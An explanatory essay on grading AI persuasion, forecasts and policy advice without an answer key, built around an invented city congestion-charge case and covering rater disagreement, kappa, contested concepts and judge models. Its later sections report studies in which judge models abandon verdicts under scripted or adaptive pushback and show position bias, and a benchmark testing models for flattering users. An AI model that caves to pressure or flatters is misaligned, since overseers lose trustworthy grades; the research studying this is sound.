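# Evaluating persuasion, forecasts and policy advice when no single judge can settle the answer

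## What grading an answer requires

Evaluating an artificial intelligence system means giving it tasks and grading its answers. Developers use the grades to compare models, train them and decide which ones to release. Much of this practice developed around tasks with an answer key, such as arithmetic, where a sum has one correct result, and programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Persuasion, policy advice and forecasting have no answer key when the system gives its answer, and informed people may disagree about that answer for years.

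In an invented example, a city council is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. It asks an AI system whether the charge would reduce traffic, what message would win residents over, and whether the city should adopt the charge at all. The system gives a 70 per cent probability that traffic will fall, drafts a leaflet, and recommends adopting the charge with a discount for low earners. The council now wants to know whether the forecast, the leaflet and the recommendation are any good.

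### A standard, the facts and a check

An evaluator is whatever grades an answer, whether a person, a panel, a program or another model. It needs a standard of quality and access to the facts the standard refers to. There must also be a way to check that the evaluator applies the standard correctly, since otherwise the grade is just another opinion. If the council had asked how many vehicles crossed its north bridge last Tuesday, all three requirements would be met. A good answer would match the true count, the city's traffic counter log would provide the facts, and a second person could check the grade against the same log.

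People who build benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models, try to make sure these conditions hold before they accept a task. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on the making of Terminal Bench, a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out work in many steps). Each Terminal Bench task needs a checking program that is almost certain to accept correct solutions and detect errors, and that runs hundreds of times without failing. Bercovich's rough test of a good task description is that if two experts each wrote a checking program from it, any solution that passed one program would also pass the other. Bercovich recommends removing tasks with subjective grading, such as a request to "make this game more fun".

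The council's request for a recommendation would fail the same test. Two experts on transport policy could read it and write very different checks, one rewarding shorter journeys and the other rewarding low costs for poor households. A benchmark builder can reasonably reject the task and pick another, but the council doesn't have that option.

Social scientists have for decades measured things that have no answer key, such as ideology and democracy. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators of generative AI should borrow their methods. Researchers first narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition tied to something observable. They then build an instrument, such as guidelines for graders, apply it, and check whether the resulting measurements are valid. For instance, to measure how far a model's output demeans social groups, they could define demeaning language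 by particular patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, and have people count them.

For the council, "good advice" might mean a recommendation that names the main costs, identifies who bears them and gives a probability for each effect it predicts. A resident who objects that this omits fairness is disputing the definition, while one who thinks the graders overlooked a cost is disputing the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want to keep these disputes apart, partly because people with no technical training can join an argument about a definition far more easily than one about a classifier. An explicit definition gives graders a standard, but validating their grades is still difficult because, as Wallach and colleagues acknowledge, abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check a measurement against.

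### Subjective, contested and speculative questions

A question is subjective when its right answer depends on the person asked. One example is whether the leaflet is pleasant to read. Residents share no common standard for this, but each can apply their own without help, so the question can be answered once someone specifies whose reading counts. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any task with several plausible labels instead of a single valid one. The narrower sense is more useful for grading advice because it separates matters of taste from disputes in which each side thinks the other is mistaken.

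Those disputes are contested questions, on which informed people disagree because they differ in values or in how they weigh evidence. Whether the city should adopt the charge is an example. A driver who opposes it thinks the city would be doing something wrong, whereas his view of the leaflet's colours might be only a matter of taste. If the disagreement is over values, there is again no common standard, but naming the person whose standard applies no longer settles the matter, since each side believes that its standard should bind everyone. If the disagreement is over evidence, the two sides may share a standard and have read the same studies, and still differ over how much a result from another city tells them about their own. No one can then independently check the evaluator's reading of the studies, because anyone competent to do so already has a reading of their own.

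The council's forecast answers a speculative question, one whose answer is a fact that nobody yet knows and that people may never observe. The standard for a correct answer can be clear even when the facts are unavailable. Waiting resolves some of these questions, because the city can count its vehicles a year later. But no one will ever observe how many vehicles would have entered the centre that year without the charge. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test on a general population.

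Wei also proposes a reason why the difference matters for what AI systems become good at. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he spells out verifiability as five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
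- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, instead of merely passing or failing.

People don't agree on what would make the council's recommendation good, and its forecast can't be checked quickly. If Wei is right, models should improve more slowly at both kinds of task than at mathematics or programming. His evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that models have solved them. This is only suggestive because, as he notes, a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with.

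Real requests rarely fall wholly under one heading. The traffic forecast is speculative, but it also lacks a standard for grading. Suppose that a year after the charge begins, traffic is down 4 per cent in the centre and up 6 per cent on the ring road (both figures invented). Even with every fact in, two honest graders can still disagree about whether traffic fell. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) separate two faults that produce this result. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little information to pick out one interpretation, and vague if it doesn't indicate where to draw the line. The council's question has both faults, because the council never said which roads it meant or how large a drop counts as a fall.

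More precise wording supplies the standard for grading a forecast, but choosing that wording can involve a contested decision about what to measure. The council could have asked whether the number of vehicles entering the charging zone on weekdays, according to the city's counters, would be at least 10 per cent lower (an invented threshold) in the first full year than in the year before. Grading the forecast would then only require waiting for the counts. But somebody had to choose the charging zone over the ring road, and people who live beside the ring road might have chosen otherwise.

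A dispute about policy can also turn out to be a dispute about facts. Suppose one councillor supports the charge and another opposes it because she expects it to drive customers away from the shops. An evaluator can ask her whether she would vote for the charge if the shops' takings held steady. If she would, the councillors disagree about a forecast, and time or better evidence could settle it. If she would still object because she thinks people shouldn't pay to use roads their taxes built, the disagreement is about values, and evidence about the shops won't settle it. The test isn't foolproof, since people can't always predict what would change their minds, but an evaluator can use it to identify which parts of a recommendation could eventually be graded against the facts.

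The leaflet also raises both a factual question and a contested one. The council could measure how many residents change their minds after reading it. But people disagree about whether the leaflet may leave out the cost to low earners in order to change more minds, and a high success rate would not help settle that.

### Judge models and reference labels

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. It may grade one answer at a time for a property such as helpfulness, or pick the better of two. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually check such a judge. They collect ratings from several people (raters) for each item in a test set, combine these into a single rating, often by majority vote, and measure how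 often the judge model gives the same one. The combined rating, which they treat as correct, is the reference label, called a gold label in much of the literature.

The reference label is in effect an answer key made from raters' opinions. This is harmless for the vehicle count on the bridge, because raters who read the log properly will all write down the same number. But treating opinions as the answer key for the recommendation is a substantive decision. Suppose seven out of ten raters call the advice good. "Good" then becomes the reference label, and a judge model that agrees with the other three is wrong by definition. The procedure can also hide a single rater's uncertainty, because a rater who finds more than one rating of the same item reasonable (called rating indeterminacy) usually has to choose one.

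### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tasks can also be sorted by how well people can judge the answers. This approach comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Some laboratories hope to have AI agents do much of that research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts a spectrum proposed by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. At one end are crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, which have clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. At the other end are fuzzy tasks, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, where it is harder to specify what makes an output good and reasonable experts may disagree.

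Some fuzzy tasks, meaning those without clear criteria, are still easy to grade. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when the people judging the answers also make systematic errors. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Belief in it was widespread despite the lack of evidence, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have graded a paper on the aether with confidence, and adding more physicists would not have corrected their shared error. Bowkis and colleagues fear similar errors in AI-written safety research, where nobody may notice them in time.

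Of the council's requests, judging whether the leaflet is clear is fuzzy and fairly easy. A carefully worded forecast has criteria as clear as those of any crisp task, but nobody can verify it on the day it is made, so it does not fit neatly on the spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. The recommendation is fuzzy, and parts of it may well be hard to supervise. Human judgement can be systematically flawed only where there is a right answer. The recommendation's claims about traffic and shops do have right answers, and every expert might make the same mistake about them. The idea of systematic error makes little sense for matters of taste. Whether it applies to disputes over values depends on whether they have right answers, which philosophers have not settled.

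Most published scores come from tasks with clear criteria for a correct answer. The forum post *benchmarking real work* argues that HCAST, a suite of software tasks for measuring what AI agents can do, contains too few tasks without such criteria, and so may overstate how well models handle long pieces of work. A council that judges a model's policy advice by its mathematics score may likewise overestimate how good the advice is.

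### Agreement beyond chance

Without an answer key, the natural way to check an evaluator is to compare it with another. But the share of answers on which they agree is a poor measure, because two raters who approve of nearly everything will often agree even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Suppose two raters each grade the same 100 pieces of advice as good or bad, each calls 80 of them good, and they agree on 74 (invented numbers). Their verdicts must be distributed as follows:

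| | Second rater: good | Second rater: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: good | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| First rater: bad | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Had each rater handed out 80 "goods" at random, both would have said "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both "bad" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance alone therefore gives an expected agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

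κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and negative values mean that the raters agree less often than chance would predict. So 74 per cent agreement is in this case not far above chance. In the table, the second rater rejected only 7 of the 20 answers that the first called bad, and chance alone would have given 4. A judge model that called every answer good would agree with either rater on 80 of the 100 answers, more often than the raters agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

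Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the two raters had each called 50 answers good and still agreed on 74, expected agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.48. Comparing kappas from two sets of answers is therefore risky when one set contains far more good answers than the other.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters. For larger groups in which not everyone has rated every item, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Alpha can also count a disagreement between "excellent" and "poor" as larger than one between "excellent" and "good".

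Neither statistic measures whether the raters' shared standard is sensible. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to get their raters to agree. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same violence category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The council could repeat the mistake if it used a checklist for good advice that left out what residents care about most, and trained its raters on it until their kappa reached 0.9 (an invented figure).

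## Disagreement among raters as error, ambiguity or difference of view

The council can't tell from a kappa of 0.19, like the one in the invented table above, why its two raters disagree. One rater may have clicked through the answers without reading them. The raters may have understood "good" differently, they may both have lacked a fact they needed, or they may want different things from a transport policy. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, retraining a rater who holds a minority view raises kappa by removing that view from the ratings.

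### Telling the sources apart

To check for carelessness, an evaluator can give raters some of the same items again a few weeks later, then look at how often each rater contradicts herself and on which items. A careless rater will contradict herself often, including on items that everyone else finds easy, while a careful rater may contradict herself too, but mostly on items where she could defend either rating.

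Asking for reasons is more direct. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Raters explained every label they gave to 500 items, then judged whether each pairing of label and explanation was valid. A label given for an invalid reason is an error, while different labels with valid reasons are legitimate variation. For example, a rater who calls the council's recommendation bad because it ignores disabled drivers has made an error if the recommendation's second paragraph exempts them. The method is laborious, since each of the 1,933 explanations required four further judgements, or 7,732 in total. GPT-4 was the best automatic substitute they tested, but it found errors less reliably than people did.

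Unclear instructions show up when raters apply the same words to concrete cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask raters whether a rule permits a given case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The two answers combine into a number x for each rater: 1 if the rule clearly permits the case, 0 if it clearly prohibits it, and 0.5 if the rater can't say either. With x̄ as the average over all raters, disagreement on the case is

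d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

which is 0 when all raters give the same firm verdict and 1 when the average is 0.5. This score splits exactly into two parts:

d = (average of 4x(1 − x) over the raters) + 4 × (variance of x between the raters)

Suppose ten raters judge whether the rule "low earners may pay half" covers a student living on a loan. If all ten answer 0.5 because they can't tell whether she is a low earner, d is 1 and comes entirely from the average, which measures each rater's own indecision. If five firmly say she may pay half and five firmly say she may not, d is again 1 but comes entirely from the variance between raters. The indecisive raters need a definition of "low earner". The firm raters may need one too, but some of them may be voting on whether students deserve a discount, which a definition won't change. The council could test its instructions to raters in the same way, since those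 are also rules.

An evaluator can test whether missing information causes the disagreement by showing half the raters an extra document, such as traffic counts from a comparable city, and checking whether their ratings move closer together than those of the other half. Dong and colleagues describe an earlier workflow by Chen and Zhang that matched the remedy to the source of disagreement. Adding context reduced individual uncertainty, and deliberation reduced differences between people. Applying one remedy to everything tended to reduce one problem but worsen the other. Dong and colleagues also recount that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement on natural language inference persisted when raters received additional context.

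An evaluator can look for differences in values or taste by comparing groups of raters. If 30 per cent of drivers and 80 per cent of bus passengers call the recommendation good (invented figures), carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap unless one group was much more careless than the other. The comparison needs a baseline, because two random halves of the drivers would also differ somewhat.

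*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to filter out careless ratings while keeping systematic differences between groups. It recovered the right labels better than traditional methods of combining ratings, but the test used synthetic data, for which the researchers had set the right labels themselves. The method can preserve only differences linked to background details the evaluator recorded. If shopkeepers disagree with other raters but the council recorded only age, the model may filter out the shopkeepers' view as noise.

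Patterns in the ratings can sometimes reveal groups of raters who interpret items differently, even without data on the raters' backgrounds. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the habits of each rater, and the relations between particular raters. In a case study on natural language inference, some pairs of raters consistently read items alike and others consistently diverged, a pattern that careless rating would not produce.

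### Essentially contested concepts

Suppose the council's two camps disagree about whether the charge is fair. They may hold rival views of fairness, or they may be using one word for two different things. W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some concepts, such as art and democracy, have no single correct use, so no argument can settle disputes about them. The disputes are still genuine, and people support their own use with respectable arguments and evidence.

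Gallie's illustration is an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. There are no points and no official judges, and the champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction or spin, though nobody can bowl with speed alone. Each team's supporters call it the champions and try to win over undecided spectators, partly by arguing about what good bowling is. From this example Gallie draws five conditions for an essentially contested concept:

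- the concept praises some achievement;
- the achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole;
- people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders;
- new circumstances can change what the achievement looks like, in ways nobody can predict;
- each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

Fairness in road charging plausibly meets all five. One councillor's main concern is that people who cause congestion should pay for it, and another's is whether people can afford the charge, but each gives the other's concern some weight. A rise in home working could change what either of them considers a fair charge.

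Gallie considers the objection that such people are merely confused, because they have two concepts and would stop arguing if they gave each its own name. He replies that the rival uses can descend from an exemplar, an earlier achievement whose authority all sides accept. If both councillors cite the city's free bus passes for pensioners as a model of fairness (an invented detail), they share one concept and are arguing over what made that policy fair. If neither accepts any of the other's examples, the evaluator should consider splitting the question. Raters might readily agree on whether a charge is proportional to road use and on whether it spares poor households. But the council still has to decide how much each matters, and the original dispute may return at that point.

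For contested concepts, a majority vote identifies what Gallie calls the "effective champions", the team with the largest and loudest support. Supporters of other teams can admit that it has this support without admitting that it plays best. Likewise, residents can accept that six of ten raters called the charge fair and still reasonably deny that it is. But an evaluator shouldn't be too quick to attribute disagreement to a contested concept, because someone who has misread the discount table has made an error even if fairness is contested.

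### Whether disagreement carries information

Computer scientists reached a similar view of majority labels from practical experience. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked groups of raters how a sentence from a medical text relates two highlighted terms. Every rater chose "treats" for a sentence calling antibiotics the first line of treatment for typhus. Raters split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence saying that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. The split reflects the vagueness of the second sentence, which only hints at what antibiotics do. A single label for each sentence would have hidden this difference in clarity.

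Aroyo and Welty also warn against writing ever more detailed instructions, because these reduce disagreement partly by forcing raters into choices they don't believe. One set of guidelines told raters to treat geographical relations as static. When a sentence described Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos of the capital, raters had to say it located her in the capital, though on one clear reading she had left it.

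Hiring specialists didn't remove the problem either. Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30 per cent of the sentences, and their overall accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the crowd. The experts sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was true, even when the sentence didn't state it.

Aroyo and Welty's experiments don't support their broad conclusion that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. The experiments concern how people interpret sentences, where a reader's understanding is part of what the researchers want to measure. The council's traffic forecast is different, because the number of vehicles next year won't depend on how raters read the forecast.

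Others object that crowds contain careless and dishonest raters, whose answers also count as information if a researcher treats all disagreement that way. Suppose one rater in ten answers "good" or "bad" at random (an invented rate). About 5 per cent of ratings will then be "bad" even for an answer that every attentive rater calls good, and nobody could tell these ratings from a real minority of 5 per cent by looking at that item alone. Aroyo and Welty accept the need for a filter, and theirs first sets aside the least clear sentences, then flags raters who consistently disagree with the crowd and generally don't agree with any other individual rater either. A rater who disagrees with the crowd but agrees with some other rater therefore passes, but a careful rater whose view nobody else shares may be flagged.

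The share of disagreement that is noise depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of human judgements about the quality of model answers. More than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If the figures were exactly 30 and 25 per cent, error would explain the disagreement in about one example in thirteen, enough to matter when comparing two closely matched models.

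Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and called the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap". The figures for these two datasets partly support their view. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) is more careful and does not classify variation as signal or noise in advance, which leaves the evaluator to investigate it.

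### Rating indeterminacy

The discussion so far assumes that each rater has one opinion to report, but under rating indeterminacy a rater has more than one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead developers to choose the wrong judge model.

An evaluator can ask raters to pick exactly one option (forced choice) or to mark every option they consider reasonable (a response set). Forced choices can be turned into a reference label by majority vote, or the evaluator can keep the share of raters who picked each option. For response sets, the evaluator can calculate the share of raters who accept each option. These shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because one rater may accept several options.

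In an invented example, the council asks ten raters whether the leaflet's sentence "Most drivers will save time" is misleading. When forced to choose, six say "not misleading" and four say "misleading". But nine think either answer is reasonable, and the tenth accepts only "not misleading". The council also tries two judge models. Judge A rates only "not misleading" as reasonable, while Judge B rates both answers as reasonable but always picks "misleading" when forced to choose.

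| | Picks "misleading" when forced | Accepts "misleading" | Accepts "not misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Judge A | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Judge B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reference label is "not misleading", so judge A is right and judge B is wrong. Judge A is also closer to the raters' forced-choice shares, 40 points away compared with 60 for judge B. Comparing the judges with the response sets reverses the ranking. The squared differences, summed over the two options, are 0.9² + 0² = 0.81 for judge A and 0.1² + 0² = 0.01 for judge B. If the council's policy is to cut any sentence that at least half the raters could reasonably call misleading, judge B makes the decision that the raters' views imply, while judge A leaves the sentence in.

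Forced choice goes wrong because it mixes what a rater accepts with how she chooses between acceptable options. When both answers seem reasonable, raters may choose "not misleading" while a judge model chooses "misleading", and their forced choices alone don't show that they accepted both. A 6 to 4 split could equally come from ten people with firm views, six of whom accept only "not misleading" and four only "misleading". In that case only 40 per cent would accept "misleading", and the council should keep the sentence. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only when the instructions specify what a rater should do if several options seem reasonable, for example by offering a "maybe" for that case.

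They tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The abstract mentions nine commercial models, but the description of the experiment lists eight judges. For each task, they used a measure of agreement with human raters to pick the best judge, then checked how well that judge filtered out bad content or estimated how common it was. Judges picked using standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31 per cent worse than those picked using response sets.

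The damage varied by task. In one natural language inference task, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also performed best. In a task on the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing the judge by that measure would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

Those losses depend on an assumption about how raters would respond, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices and the researchers had to simulate the response sets. They varied the probability that a rater who denied a property, such as toxicity, would also have accepted the opposite answer. In the leaflet example this probability is 5/6, because five of the six raters who chose "not misleading" would have accepted "misleading". The simulated values stayed within the range that the judge models showed,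 which for fluency was 0.1 to 0.53. The best forced-choice measure came close to the response-set measure until the probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. An evaluator can find out whether real raters are above or below that level by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. Doing so for 100 items was enough to recover most of the benefit.

### Who does the rating

Even with a perfect rating form, the results depend on who does the rating. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compare the same pairs of answers from six models. The two experts disagreed on half of the items. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, so no rule was needed to settle disagreements within a group. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6 per cent of these items, counting a tie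 as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. On a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5 per cent of comparable items.

These figures alone don't show that expertise explains the disagreement, because two raters are a very small sample of a pool. Suppose the two pools were identical, and for each item there was one answer that every rater independently had a 0.8 probability of preferring (an invented figure). Of the items on which both pairs were unanimous, about 11 per cent would still have opposite winners by chance. Isolating the effect of expertise would require comparing two pairs of experts on the same items, and MultiPref has only one pair per item. Whatever the cause, a different set of raters would have reversed many of the individual labels, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them.

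The six models ranked in the same order with either pool. A reversal that hurts a model on one item can help it on another, so much of the disagreement cancels out when Jha averages over thousands of comparisons. Each model's win rate still shifts by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, so any two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5 per cent chance of switching order.

With six models, most gaps were wide enough to keep the ranking order unchanged. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38 per cent chance of swapping, and resampling the items changed at least one model's rank 28 per cent of the time. If ten models shared the same range of win rates, the probability of at least one change would rise to 86 per cent, and with twenty it would reach 99.97 per cent. These projections assume evenly spaced models and independent, normally distributed shifts, and Jha has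 only six models to check them against. Still, real leaderboards often have many models close together, which would make changes more likely.

The choice of raters also affects how good a judge model looks. Jha tested three open-weight judges, and each agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha first attributed the gap to noise in the labels, but withdrew that explanation because it implies a larger gap for more consistent judges, and the most consistent of the three had the smallest. The cause is still unknown. Developers who report that a judge "agrees with humans" should specify which group of raters they mean.

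### Replacing the single reference label

Instead of reducing ratings to a single label, an evaluator can keep the whole distribution and score a judge on how closely it predicts that distribution. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes shared tasks for researchers that do this with the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a judge predicts a split of 70 to 30 and raters split 60 to 40, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the judge loses a little credit instead of being marked right or wrong.

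The main drawback of using a distribution is the number of raters it requires. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution on their sentences stabilized only at about 15 raters per sentence, and they expected this number to vary between subject areas. A distribution also keeps careless ratings along with considered ones, and if it comes from forced choices, it has the fault shown in the leaflet example.

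A set of acceptable ratings avoids that fault and suits items that are ambiguous or on which each rater can see both sides. Marking every reasonable option takes raters more thought than picking one, so each rating costs more. Somebody also has to decide what share of raters must accept an option before it enters the set. If that threshold is low, almost any answer will count as acceptable on many items, and those items will no longer help to distinguish a good model from a bad one. A set can also conceal a conflict. If half the residents accept only "fair" and half accept only "unfair", a low threshold puts both ratings in the set, just as it would if every resident accepted both.

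Separate labels for each group keep that conflict visible. The council could report that drivers call the charge unfair and bus passengers call it fair, and decide later how to combine the two views. At 15 raters per group, four groups would need 60 raters for every item. The evaluator must also record who gave each rating, information that is missing from many datasets. Jha had to abandon two further datasets, one because no two people had rated the same item and the other because it included only combined scores.

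A majority label for each group hides dissent within that group, just as one for the whole city does. The council also has to decide which groups to recognise. Commuters from outside the city would pay the charge every working day, but a panel of city residents would include none of them.

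## The case for and against a single automated judge

If the council collected separate human ratings from four groups of residents, it would need a new set whenever the AI system changed. A judge model could grade the same answers in minutes, but one model's standard of "good" would then replace the views of all four groups.

### What judge models do well

Judge models make large-scale evaluation possible. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models for harmful social behaviour in conversation, such as flattering users or failing to tell them that they are talking to an AI system. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, returned 91,263 verdicts, while the people who checked its work supplied 540. Running a leading model on all 1.4 million real conversations that they searched for suitable test messages would still have been too expensive, so they used a small model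 for the first sorting.

Judge models also give fairly consistent verdicts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine judges by asking for the same verdict several times, adding meaningless characters to the instructions, and swapping the order of two arguments. On average, each judge changed between 2 and 9 per cent of its verdicts.

The main argument for a single automated judge is that it agrees with people. Huang and colleagues had two annotators decide whether each of 90 model replies broke a given rule. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, and the judge agreed with them at 0.71. If the judge agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other, replacing the second annotator with the judge loses little.

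Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same pattern across a wider range of tasks. They took one yes-or-no classification, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models and the three authors labelled the texts from identical written instructions. In the seven studies where the authors agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the authors averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Workers recruited online agreed with the authors less than the models did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that label quality alone gives researchers little reason to prefer attentive human coders over models.

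The human judges in this comparison were the authors, who had no training in the tasks and never discussed hard cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more, giving the model a higher standard to match. It is also easy to match people who barely agree. On emotive rhetoric, the authors' alpha was −0.02, which a model could match by guessing.

Automated judges have done worse on more subjective qualities. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen hired professional scriptwriters to write hundreds of everyday dialogues, had models continue them from each turn, and collected five people's ratings of every continuation. Single judge models tracked those ratings poorly. Deciding whether a text is about taxes is fairly close to counting vehicles on a bridge, but deciding whether a reply is reasonable is closer to grading the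 council's recommendation.

### An argument against relying on one judge

The case against using a single judge on contested questions rests on four claims:

- developers can validate a judge only by comparing its verdicts with a reference, usually labels from human raters;
- on contested questions, that reference depends on who did the rating;
- a judge that matches the reference has therefore reproduced some people's opinions, and the answers it approves may still be bad;
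- training a model against the judge concentrates the remaining errors where the judge is least likely to see them.

If all four claims are true, a council that relies on one judge applies the opinions of a group it may never have chosen, and can't tell from the grades when those opinions are wrong. But each claim faces a serious objection, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

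### Testing a judge without a reference

Validating a judge does not always require a reference, because some faults are visible without one. If a judge picks whichever of two leaflets comes first, swapping their order reveals this, even if nobody knows which leaflet is better.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran such tests as part of an audit of 21 judges from nine providers, covering about 541,000 judgments. Two judges that companies use in production had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but also had what the researchers call severe position bias. Both can be true of the same judge because one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. The researchers found little support for another common worry, that judges favour long answers. The effect was below 0.011 for every judge, although they measured it with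 only one set of grading instructions.

A judge can pass these tests and still be useless. One that called every leaflet good would never change its mind, and the order of the leaflets would make no difference. To rule that out, the council needs some reference after all, and it needs to measure agreement properly. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than the share of matching verdicts, for every judge. That the gap appeared everywhere is no surprise, because it follows from the formula for kappa:

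observed − κ = expected × (1 − observed) / (1 − expected)

Percentage agreement is higher than kappa, which corrects for chance, whenever there is some disagreement and some chance agreement. If a seller advertised 80 per cent agreement (an invented figure) and the gap were 33 to 41 points, kappa would lie between 0.39 and 0.47. The judges' rankings also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on a published test may do badly on transport policy.

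Agreement on a single occasion also doesn't show whether a verdict would survive a challenge. *Jagged Judges* tested this with borderline items on safety, toxicity, AI-written text and political answers. After each of nine judges gave its verdict, the researchers pushed back for up to ten turns. They used scripted messages, such as a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, or another model that adapted its arguments to the conversation. Scripted pressure changed 25 to 71 per cent of verdicts, and the adaptive persuader changed 62 to 91 per cent. A judge's consistency when simply asked again was a poor guide to its stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent when asked again, but it changed 44 per cent of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

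The invented reviewers led judges to change 69 per cent of their yes-or-no verdicts on whether a political answer amounted to a refusal and 71 per cent on whether a person or an AI had written a text, compared with 25 per cent on toxicity. The authorship question has a definite answer but few visible clues to it, so conflicting values aren't the only cause of unstable verdicts.

Where reference labels existed, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the label, as did 70 per cent under the adaptive persuader. The researchers infer that the judges' tendency to please overpowers accurate reassessment. But these shares also depend on how often the judges were right to begin with, because on a yes-or-no question, changing a correct verdict always makes it wrong. If a judge started out right on 70 per cent of items (an invented figure) and then changed verdicts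 at random, about 70 per cent of its changes would move away from the label. The results therefore show that pressure lowers accuracy, but not that correct verdicts are easier to dislodge than incorrect ones.

Selecting hard items inflated some of the rates. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted pressure changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, while the adaptive persuader did as well as before. The researchers did not test human raters under the same pressure, and people may also give way. These results matter little for most judges today, which deliver one verdict and never receive a reply. They would matter if the council let the AI system that wrote the recommendation answer the judge's criticisms, because the final grade would then partly measure how well the system argues.

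### Whose standard a judge applies

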